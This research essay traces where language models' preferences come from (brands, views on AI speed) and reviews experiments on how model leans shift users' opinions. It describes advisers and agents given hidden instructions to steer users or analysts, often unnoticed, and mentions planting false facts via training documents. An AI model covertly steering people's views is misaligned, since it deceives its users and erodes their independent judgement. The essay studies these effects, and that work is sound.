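Most models name Nike when asked for any brand of running shoe, but they recommend Brooks. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, looked for the source of such differences. Parikh asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 product categories. Separately, Parikh asked them for a recommendation and then asked, "Which one would you pick?" In 26 categories, the brand the models picked most often was not the one they named most often. For example, they most often named Chrome but picked Firefox, and most often named Google's search engine but picked DuckDuckGo.

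Many developers don't publish copies of a model from the intermediate stages of its training, so Parikh used three open models whose developer publishes a copy after every stage. The models are first pretrained on ordinary text. They then go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitate sample answers, and direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Parikh gave every copy the same short lists of brands and measured how strongly it preferred the brand that the 102 models usually picked over the one they usually named.

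| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Change during preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points |

Reinforcement learning barely changed these figures. The timing is less certain for OLMo 3 7B, because its sampled answers, unlike its underlying probabilities, changed during reinforcement learning. All three models also come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe.

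Tulu's preference for Firefox came partly from pretraining. The pretrained model completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. It already associated Chrome with being well known and Firefox with being recommended, and preference optimisation strengthened the association between Firefox and recommendations.

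It did so with almost no examples about brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers used for OLMo 3, Parikh found only three in which the better answer to a request for advice named the favoured brand first. The training rule shows how this is possible. For each pair, the procedure adjusts the weights to reduce

−log σ(*β*(*Δ*₁ − *Δ*₂))

where *Δ*₁ and *Δ*₂ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the better and worse answers since the stage began, *β* is a fixed number and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls when the better answer gains ground on the worse one. Since every answer comes from the same weights, each adjustment can also affect answers to questions that none of the pairs contain. Asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B picked pesto 5 percent of the time after pretraining and 67 percent after preference optimisation.

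Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the models that rate training answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tulu 3. Where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one the pretrained version of Tulu favoured, preference optimisation moved Tulu about 8 points towards GPT-4o's choice, with a 90 percent interval from 2 to 14. Parikh had to use a newer release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers, so the comparison is approximate.

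Researchers could trace a view on technological speed in the same way, using the same published copies. They could start with the sentence openings "A well-known proposal for AI policy is" and "On AI policy, I recommend", and compare the continuations after pretraining. They could then give every copy a choice between no new restrictions, a 90-day wait before release and a ban on the largest training runs. If support for the wait jumped during preference optimisation, they could search the preference pairs for examples about AI policy. If they found few, they could repeat that stage with a different judge model and see whether the jump changed.

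Results for brands might not hold for policy, because developers train models to withhold opinions on some political questions but not on shoe brands. The open models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and their training text ends before the laboratory heads called for a slowdown.

### What developers ask of their models

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) says the assistant must never steer a user towards an agenda of its own. OpenAI counts leaving out certain viewpoints and refusing to discuss a controversy as steering. On factual questions, the assistant should follow the evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give the relevant context without taking a stance, unless fundamental human rights are at issue. A sample answer about raising taxes on the wealthy lists arguments from both sides without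 endorsing either.

"Should AI slow down?" combines a factual question, how likely extinction is, with a moral one, how much growth to give up for safety. Nobody knows the answer to the first, but a model following these rules might still give a number for it and decline to answer the second. That would explain why it is easier to survey models' risk estimates than their policy views.

But users can override the neutral default. The Korean newspaper told each model to give its own judgement, so GPT-5.6 Sol could recommend a conditional slowdown without breaking the 2025 rules. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and the sample reply begins by flipping an imaginary coin. If a model learned to do this, a researcher who made it choose between a pause and no pause would be recording random answers.

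OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of its five values is now human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version philosophically similar to the old one. The new version includes a warning against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". This fits OpenAI's position in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one for its models to pursue independently. A model that quietly favoured a pause in its advice would break these rules even if a pause were the right policy.

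Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on character and judgement than on rules. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 sets a similar default for contested questions. Claude should offer balanced information and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If asked for its view, it may decline to share it while admitting that it has one. The default allows for judgement, and Claude Opus 5 exercised it when it told the newspaper that it favoured a slowdown.

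Both companies have also written their own views of technology into these documents. In the January constitution, Anthropic says it supports efforts to pace the frontier of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. It presents this as the company's view and doesn't instruct Claude to share it. But Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and the cheese experiment suggests that reading an explanation of a value can affect which opinions a model adopts. The statement may therefore have influenced Claude Opus 5's answer to the newspaper, but it may have had no effect, since GPT-5.6 Sol gave a fairly similar answer and the 2025 Model Spec contains no such statement.

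OpenAI's 2025 rules asked the assistant for "rational optimism", which meant sharing the company's belief that AI and other technologies can improve lives, while taking the risks seriously and not promoting new technology blindly. Andreessen would probably accept the first half of that, and Amodei could accept all of it, so the rule encourages a favourable attitude to technology without specifying how fast it should advance. Mowshowitz notes that the October revision removed two other sections on the assistant's outlook, "love humanity" and "be curious". If the section on optimism was also removed, comparing models trained before and after the revision might reveal its influence, although much else will have changed between them.

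Published rules are only a rough guide to behaviour. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their own developers' documents and had a model from the same developer judge the responses. Anthropic's model complied in 82 percent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 percent and Google's in 64 percent. Some of the failures were judging errors, such as marking models down for explaining how to perform CPR because OpenAI's rule on emergencies calls for a disclaimer and generic advice.

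Ahmed and colleagues also tested OpenAI's optimism rule, but their main example was a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. GPT-4.1 broke the rule by promising too much. This example tests optimism about a person's prospects, and a model that reassures failing students could still predict that AI will end badly.

### Government rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that lets federal agencies buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's examples are mostly about race and gender, and it doesn't mention the pace of AI.

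Its effect on answers about speed is therefore probably indirect. If officials began to treat a pause as a partisan cause, companies that sell to the government would have a reason to train their models to stay neutral on it. Models from different American companies would then give more similar answers, which researchers surveying them could mistake for agreement about whether a pause is a good idea.

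China's rules reach further because they apply to services offered to the public. Under measures issued in 2023, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Companies need a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 percent of the time, and the others at most 2.8 percent.

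Differences in training text probably don't explain all of this. If censored Chinese text were the cause, models should refuse more often in Chinese than in English. Every model did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. That second difference also narrowed on less sensitive subjects. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the measures took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

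None of this concerned technological speed. A general question about whether AI should slow down seems unlikely to trigger the Chinese rules, and Chinese models answered Kauk's question about extinction readily enough. "Should China sign a treaty that halts frontier AI?" might trigger them, because it touches on national security. A researcher could ask both questions, plus a third about the United States signing, and check whether Chinese models refuse only the one about China.

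### Four explanations for the agreement

Models from 33 developers put the risk from AI in a much narrower range than human experts do. Kauk raises several possible explanations but doesn't claim to have determined which are correct. The models may be repeating published estimates, or they may have absorbed the same arguments from the same web pages. Similar post-training could also have pushed their answers together, or they may simply be good at judging the question.

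Other evidence besides the 18 percent of explanations also suggests copying. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next century at one in ten, and many later writers repeated the figure. One version of the question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the median answer was 10 percent. Models most often give the same number and the same cause. They seem to agree less when a question has no famous answer to repeat. Three models gave the Korean newspaper three different recommendations, and Opper's 46 models split over whether to continue. Those tests are small and informal, but we would expect this difference in agreement if models were copying famous answers.

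Shared text could have the same effect even if models don't copy numbers from it. A model trained on thousands of essays that describe the risk as serious but unlikely might give 10 percent because it is a round number that fits the description. Researchers could test this by questioning models from several developers that have had only pretraining. If those models already cluster near 10 percent, post-training isn't needed to explain the agreement.

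Post-training can make models more alike. Baines and colleagues compared a model that had read about the charter with one that hadn't. After fine-tuning on sample answers, the two differed by 34 percentage points in how often they followed it, but after reinforcement learning without written reasoning they differed by only 8. Developers who use the same few judge models may also pass the judges' preferences on to their own models, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o's preferences for certain brands. Post-training explains similar policy recommendations better than similar probabilities, because a rater might reward a moderate tone but has no obvious reason to prefer 10 percent to 5.

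Better judgement is the explanation with the least support. Kauk cites evidence that models can partly predict which questions they will get right and describe habits they acquired in training, so a capable model might know something about how dangerous systems like itself could become. Newer models do agree more closely, but the more expensive models, which are probably more capable, give higher estimates. If greater capability brought better judgement, the right answer would presumably lie above 10 percent, and the clustering at 10 percent would need another explanation.

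| Explanation | Possible test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying published estimates | Train a model on documents about an invented expert survey with a median of 30 percent | Its estimate moves close to 30 percent |
| Other shared text | Remove published estimates from the training text but keep the arguments | Models still cluster near 10 percent |
| Similar post-training | Train two copies of one pretrained model with different judge models | The copies give clearly different estimates |
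| Better judgement | Compare estimates with accuracy on forecasts whose outcomes become known after training | The most accurate models agree most closely, even where no estimates exist to copy |

The invented survey is the easiest of these tests to run, because Slocum and colleagues have already shown that about 40,000 documents can plant a false fact in a model. It would show whether models copy such figures from their training data, but not whether they copied the real ones. Testing that would require training a model without the real estimates, as Kauk proposes. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip to train each of their small models from scratch, and a model of that size might not give stable probabilities. Filtering is also imprecise, because an article that reports an estimate usually argues for it too, so removing the article removes both the estimate and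 the argument.

The explanations can also both be true, because published estimates are part of the shared training text and the judge models learned from much of that text too. An experiment could separate the two influences by training four copies of one model, one for each combination of including or excluding the published estimates and using a cautious or a bold judge. Whichever change shifted the answers more would be the stronger influence. I would guess that the published estimates matter more for the model's own risk estimates, and that the judge matters more for its advice about a pause.

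## How a model's lean affects the people it advises

A model's lean towards faster or slower technology matters to other people only if it changes what they think or do, which could happen in three ways. The model can argue for a view openly, as Claude Opus 5 did when it told the Korean newspaper that it favoured a slowdown. It can suggest the next words while someone writes an article or a speech. It can also make small choices within a longer piece of work, such as which costs to count in a study of AI regulation, so that the result favours one side even though nobody argued for it.

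Researchers have run randomised experiments on each route, but hardly any were about the pace of technology. Only one clearly included the speed of AI, in one of its five invented scenarios. The others were about elections, social media, the death penalty, farm advice or shopping. In nearly all of them, the researchers told the model which side to take. The results therefore show how far a lean can move people, but the leans that models have by default may move them less.

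### Open argument

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited almost 77,000 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a model instructed to change their minds. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 British political issues. Talking with a model changed people's agreement with a political statement 41 to 52 percent more than reading a short message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

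The most persuasive set-up moved people's views by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. Tailoring the argument to the individual added very little. Giving many checkable facts helped most, and a prompt that told the model to give them was 27 percent more persuasive than a basic one. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

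*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found smaller effects where people had mostly made up their minds. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, models moved voters who supported the other side by about 10 points. Here too, models persuaded people much less when they weren't allowed to use facts.

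Neither paper reports a separate result for the speed of technology. I would expect persuasion about an AI pause to work more as it did in the Canadian and Polish elections than in the American one, because few people have spent years defending a position on a pause. A model could also easily select facts that support its side. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean risk estimate is more than three times the median, so a model that favours restraint could accurately cite the mean, while one that favours speed could accurately cite the median.

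*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which a persuader chooses which true facts to tell a listener. In the AI policy scenario, the persuader tries to get the listener to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal can raise or lower the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener knows only five. In every game, the listener starts out preferring one proposal and would prefer a second if fully informed, but will choose the third, the persuader's, after learning two particular facts.

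In an invented game of this kind, the listener values safety and speed equally, doesn't care about public trust, and treats an unknown effect as no effect.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed of development |
|---|---|---|
| A, which the persuader wants | Improves (unknown to the listener) | Stays the same |
| B | Improves (unknown to the listener) | Rises (unknown to the listener) |
| C | Improves | Falls (unknown to the listener) |

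The listener first prefers C, the only proposal with a known benefit. The persuader then reveals that C slows development and that A improves safety. A now looks best, and the listener chooses it without hearing that B would have provided both safety and speed. Both statements were true, so fact-checking them would not have helped.

Moore and colleagues compared the persuasiveness of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with that of people. Against a program that responded only to relevant information, o3 excelled when it was shown the program's information and preferences, but did no better than chance when it had to ask for them. People did moderately well in both cases. With human listeners, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, whether the listeners played assigned roles or acted on their own values, but the advantage was statistically significant only when o3 had information about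 the listener. Users often supply such information in ordinary use. For example, a user who writes "I want the cures, but I'm afraid of losing control" has told the model which benefits to mention and which to leave out.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the speed of AI development, and it isn't very close. In the first two experiments, the researchers assigned the values, so some listeners had to favour fast development and low public trust whatever their own views. The results show who persuades better, but not whether people are easier to move towards speed or towards restraint.

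Users can reject an open argument only if they recognise it as an argument. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. In it, 233 people consulted AI advisers about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. These advisers made the odds that people preferred that option roughly five to eight times higher. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points on questions about money and up to 20 on emotional problems. Even so, 76 to 87 percent of people called these advisers helpful. A high satisfaction rating for a policy assistant would therefore be poor evidence that its advice is balanced.

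Advice can also give people an opinion where they had none. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. With AI advice available, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", even when the advice appeared without their asking. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

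Those questions had right answers. "I don't know" is a reasonable reply when asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but a person who asks a model will probably hear something close to 10 percent. If the same thing happens with this question, the model's estimate may mainly affect people who had no estimate before, and it would make them more certain whether or not it made them more worried.

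### Suggestions while a person writes

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, labelled their writing assistants "techno-optimist" and "techno-pessimist", but the question was whether social media is good for society. Someone can think that social media does harm and still want faster progress in AI, so the experiment is evidence that a model's lean can affect users' views, but not that it affects their views on how fast technology should advance.

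The 1,506 participants, all in the United States, wrote at least five sentences in reply to a post on a mock discussion page. About a third wrote unaided. The rest used an assistant built on the now-obsolete GPT-3. When they paused for three-quarters of a second, it began suggesting at least two more sentences, which they could accept word by word. The model had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. One instruction came just before the participant's latest sentence, because the model otherwise began to agree with people who argued strongly for the other side.

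People with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue for the assistant's side in a given sentence. They wrote 63 percent of their sentences without any suggestion and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. The effect was larger among people who finished quickly, so haste explains part of it, but it was still clear among those who took four to six minutes.

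Participants' opinions moved less than their writing did. In a later survey, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35 percent of those without an assistant. Jakesch and colleagues report an effect size of 0.22, meaning average opinion moved by about a fifth of the usual spread between people. The effect size for the critical assistant was 0.19. Both effects are small by the usual conventions, but the task took about six minutes.

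Most people did not notice the assistant's lean. Among people whose existing view it supported, only 10 percent said its suggestions weren't balanced and reasonable. That rose to 30 percent among people whose view it opposed, though more than half of them still called it balanced. The posts differed from the first sentence onwards, which suggests that good arguments didn't gradually win people over. People without a firm opinion may instead have written something under the assistant's influence and then inferred their opinion from it.

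Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions beforehand, which is a weakness of their experiment. They asked people afterwards what they used to think, and those answers had also shifted slightly towards the assistant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues largely fixed this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, which reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. In the second, with 1,097 people, they measured opinions weeks in advance and used the newer GPT-4, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for people convicted of serious crimes.

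Opinions moved about half a point towards the assistant's side on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That is about 12 points out of 100, which, roughly compared, isn't far below the shift Hackenburg and colleagues got from a model set up to be as persuasive as possible. Opinions also shifted among people who accepted none of the suggested text, so the effect can't all come from people inferring their opinions from what they wrote. Reading the suggestions may have been enough to change their views.

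Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that neither warning people about bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift in their views, although they had expected a warning to protect people, as it does with misinformation. A notice under a text box saying that the assistant may be biased about AI policy would therefore probably do little.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that this happens because the layout draws writers' attention to each suggestion just as they are working out what to think, and because feeling still in charge makes them accept the text more easily. This explanation comes from observing writers, not from testing each cause separately, and the assistant they used was also set up to take sides.

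The most relevant writers for technological speed are probably those with the largest audiences, such as columnists and speechwriters. Researchers would first have to find out how a current assistant completes "The government's first priority on AI should be". If most completions were about adoption and growth, the assistant would lean towards speed in speeches on the subject, whatever it said when asked about a pause. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) provides a good way to measure the effect on audiences. In that study, 7,996 readers rated their stance on political propositions from 0 to 100 before and after reading short paragraphs, some written with AI and some without. They also read one paragraph on an unrelated subject, such as coral reefs. Researchers could use the same procedure with paragraphs about a waiting period for new models.

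### Judgement calls in delegated work

People increasingly give models whole tasks instead of questions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026.

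The 50 participants were professionals experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference a policy makes. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, which ran on the model Claude Opus 4.8. Their client was Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for any farm that wanted it. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either offering it to every farm or closing it. The board had said it needed a gain of about 3 to 4 percent.

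On the way, the analysts faced four choices with two defensible options each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much each group changed over time |
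| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each produces |

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the analyst's agent would favour. A hidden system prompt told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know any of this, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none of them guessed.

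On the four analytical decisions, they went with the agent's option 86 percent of the time, when a useless agent would have scored 50. The trial's main measure expresses this as a difference. If an option gets 86 percent of choices when the agent favours it and 14 percent when the agent opposes it, the lean is worth 72 percentage points. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered four such estimates:

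| What the agent's lean might change | Effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option analysts chose on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Which policy they recommended | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Whether they recommended a policy that didn't fit their own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Whether they abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The last row is the best evidence that analysts weren't just adopting the agent's view when they had none of their own. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 percent of the time, which implies a rate of only about 7 percent when it agreed. But this result probably rests on a few dozen decisions at most, because on 77 percent of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst took any position. On 39 percent, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

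Afterwards, most analysts recalled their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else. If a minister asked such an analyst to explain their choice, the analyst would give good reasons, and the minister couldn't know that a different coin flip might have led the analyst to give equally good reasons for the opposite choice.

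The agent was also useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) ("AI quietly leads experts astray") reports that 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 percent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. On these figures, an organisation that banned agents to protect its independence would get slower work with more mistakes.

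Checking for mistakes doesn't solve the problem either, because both options were defensible. This may be why neither years of research, self-rated expertise, education, nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. Expertise did help guard against invalid work in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which twenty professionals did the same data-science hiring test with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions, while experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work. The sample is tiny, and people chose how much to delegate. Still, the two findings are consistent, since an expert who looks for errors will catch a wrong calculation but has no reason to object to a reasonable choice of what to measure.

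### How four small choices can settle a policy

The direct effect on the final recommendation was 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The range of plausible values runs from about −1 to 35 points, so the trial is compatible with almost no direct effect or a large one. It therefore does not establish that analysts let the agent choose the method but decided on the final recommendation themselves.

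Herdagdelen and colleagues warn against that conclusion, because the analytical choices had already done much to determine the recommendations. In an invented example, the service raises yields by 5 percent but also makes farms spend more, so yield relative to costs rises by only 2 percent. The service is then above the board's threshold on the first measure but below it on the second. Once an analyst has accepted the agent's measure, the recommendation follows from the estimate. In the trial, the agent's leans on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

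That analysis was exploratory, and I'd treat the 82 percent figure with more caution than the 86 percent. Four decisions with two possible leans each make 16 combinations, which leaves about three analysts per combination. With so few, it is easy to find a pattern that wouldn't appear in a new group.

Herdagdelen and colleagues filed their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which gave them more freedom than usual to choose what to report. This could have affected the borderline results, but no plausible choice of analysis would turn 50 percent into 86. The task design is a bigger limitation. The data were synthetic, nothing real depended on the answer, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. A civil servant who has worked on AI policy for years would presumably start with more opinions. The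 researchers had also told the agent to take a side, although a version without that instruction still made the same five choices in 91 percent of its runs.

The trial didn't test anyone's opinion about technological speed. But studies of AI policy involve the same kind of choices, and some can reverse the answer. For example, in the one-off gamble based on Jones's formulas, a 10 percent risk of extinction is worth taking for ten times today's consumption if the analyst sets γ, the coefficient of risk aversion, to 1 (logarithmic utility), but not if it is set to 3. If an agent writes "I'll use logarithmic utility, which is standard," it has chosen speed, and most readers of the report will skip that sentence.

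Several other choices work the same way. The analyst must decide whether AI will cut death rates, how much to discount the future, whether extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, and how much risk remains after a delay. A researcher could repeat the trial using these four decisions, with a 90-day waiting period as the policy. If the effect were similar to the one on farm statistics, an agent that never mentioned a pause could influence an analyst's recommendation more than one that argued about it openly.

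Some of the researchers who produce such studies already use AI agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March of that year. About 20 percent used a coding agent more than once a week, with higher shares among economists (39 percent) and political scientists (25 percent). The survey probably overstates use across the profession, because the invitation offered access to a paid Claude account, though use may have grown since. Nearly all the agent users had AI write code for data analysis, and many also asked it for advice on methods. A ministry that bans its staff from using AI may therefore still rely on studies in which an agent suggested the method.

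The proposed remedies all try to make the choices visible. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's opinion before offering their own. Turner would add a standing instruction to the agent's settings, telling it to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. KIberblick advises users to write down their own inclination before typing the prompt, so that the first opinion comes from a person. A general warning did nothing for users of writing assistants. These remedies are more promising because they give the analyst a second option to consider. But they would take time, and saving time is a large part of why people use agents.

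### Ministers, legislators and civil servants

Officials use these models, but the public knows about it mostly from interviews and a few records. In March 2025, *New Scientist* published the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, after a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked, among other things, why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The model listed obstacles including limited awareness, worries about regulation and a lack of government support.

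This is the closest recorded case to a minister consulting a model about the speed of technology. Kyle assumed in his question that adoption was too slow, and the model accepted this, so it is hard to tell whether the model leaned towards speed or just followed him. The list might still have mattered, because a government can treat each obstacle on it as something to remove. Kyle's department said that such use did not replace advice from officials.

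Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. For example, he asked what other countries had done and whether to think the complete opposite. Critics replied that Swedes hadn't voted for ChatGPT. Asking for the opposite view is close to what Herdagdelen and colleagues recommend, although the opposing arguments a user sees still depend on the model.

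Legislators have also used models for drafting, and some of the earliest texts were about AI. In January 2023, the American congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, that urged Congress to pay attention to AI. It asked for AI to be safe and ethical, with its benefits widely shared and its risks kept low. These goals were broad enough that Andreessen, Amodei and Scher could all support them. The same month, the Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold proposed a bill, drafted with ChatGPT's help, that would make companies register large generative models with the state's attorney general. This bill did take a side, which Finegold had chosen before the drafting began.

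A water-meter law in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre is a better example of a model adding something. The councillor Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city charging residents for stolen meters. By press accounts, ChatGPT added a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter and excused the resident from paying for water if the city missed it. The council passed the bill unanimously in 2023, and Rosário revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. A model's lean on technological speed could appear in details like this deadline, since anyone drafting a rule on new AI models has to decide whether testers get 14 days or 90.

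Governments have since gone beyond individual experiments. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help write and revise its laws. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, largely to save time. In Britain, 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's models, for three months in late 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the business department found no firm evidence that the time saved made its staff more productive.

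Another British tool, called Consult, sorts the public's replies to government consultations into themes, and the Scottish government tried it on a consultation about cosmetic procedures. This sorting involves the kind of judgement calls that Herdagdelen and colleagues studied. For example, a reply to a consultation on AI might say that companies should prove their models safe before release. A tool could file it under "support for safety standards" or "support for a pause", and the choice would change the summary that the minister reads.

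The British evaluations measured time, satisfaction and accuracy, but apparently nobody has measured whether a model changed the content of a government's policy. Interviews can't settle this because, if officials are like the analysts in the trial, most would explain their decision with the model's arguments without mentioning the model. Comparing laws written with and without AI wouldn't settle it either, because the governments that first adopt AI for drafting probably have different attitudes to technology from the rest.

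An experiment could test whether a model's lean affects what people draft with its advice. Researchers would give several hundred civil servants the same brief on a fictional country's AI bill and an hour with an agent whose lean on the waiting period, the size of model covered and the burden of proof had been set at random. The researchers would then compare the drafts. This would have to be a training exercise, since no government could defend assigning hidden leans to the advice behind a real law.

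## What happens when many people consult the same few models

A lean that moves one reader slightly could matter a great deal if millions of people consult the same model, or it could vanish in the average. Three quantities decide which:

average shift in opinion = share of people who consult models on the subject × effect on each of them × net lean

The net lean is what remains after opposing leans cancel out. If 65 percent of conversations about AI policy involve models that favour restraint and 35 percent involve models that favour speed just as strongly, the net lean is 0.65 − 0.35, or 0.3. It is 1 if every model leans the same way and 0 if the two sides balance.

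### A cautious case and a high case

Nobody seems to have measured these quantities for the speed of AI, so any estimate has to use data on other subjects. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 percent of respondents worldwide said they got news from chatbots every week. The cautious estimate assumes that half of these people ask about the speed of AI. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), about four in ten used chatbots to search for information. The high estimate assumes that all of them ask about the speed of AI.

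The effect sizes come from the persuasion experiments. Models shifted committed American voters by about 2 points out of 100, and people who wrote with an opinionated assistant shifted by roughly 12. Even 2 points may overstate the effect of a lean that nobody instructed the model to adopt.

Gottfried and colleagues found that 44 percent of American adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Gemini. If the two models leaned in opposite directions, nobody used both, and other models had no effect, the net lean would be (44 − 25) / (44 + 25), or about 0.3. The high case for the net lean assumes that nine conversations in ten lean the same way.

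| Quantity | Cautious case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Share who consult models about the speed of AI | 5% (half of a surveyed 10%) | 40% (surveyed, if all of them ask) |
| Effect on each person, out of 100 | 2 points (assumed) | 12 points (assumed) |
| Net lean | 0.3 (assumed) | 0.8 (assumed) |
| Average shift | 0.03 points | 3.8 points |

To turn these shifts into votes, suppose that support for a pause follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points and that the public is evenly split. In the cautious case, about one person in 2,000 would change sides. In the high case, one side's vote would rise from 50 to 56 percent, which would decide a close referendum but not overturn a large majority. About two-thirds of Americans told Pew in February 2026 that AI was advancing too fast, and a shift of 3.8 points towards speed would cut a majority of that size to about 61 percent.

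The estimates also depend on how long the effect lasts. If about 40 percent of it survives a month, as in the British persuasion experiments, the high case shrinks to 1.5 points unless people keep consulting models. The effect could also be larger than estimated, because six in ten Americans read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. These summaries reach people who never decided to consult a model, though a two-line summary probably changes their views less than a conversation would.

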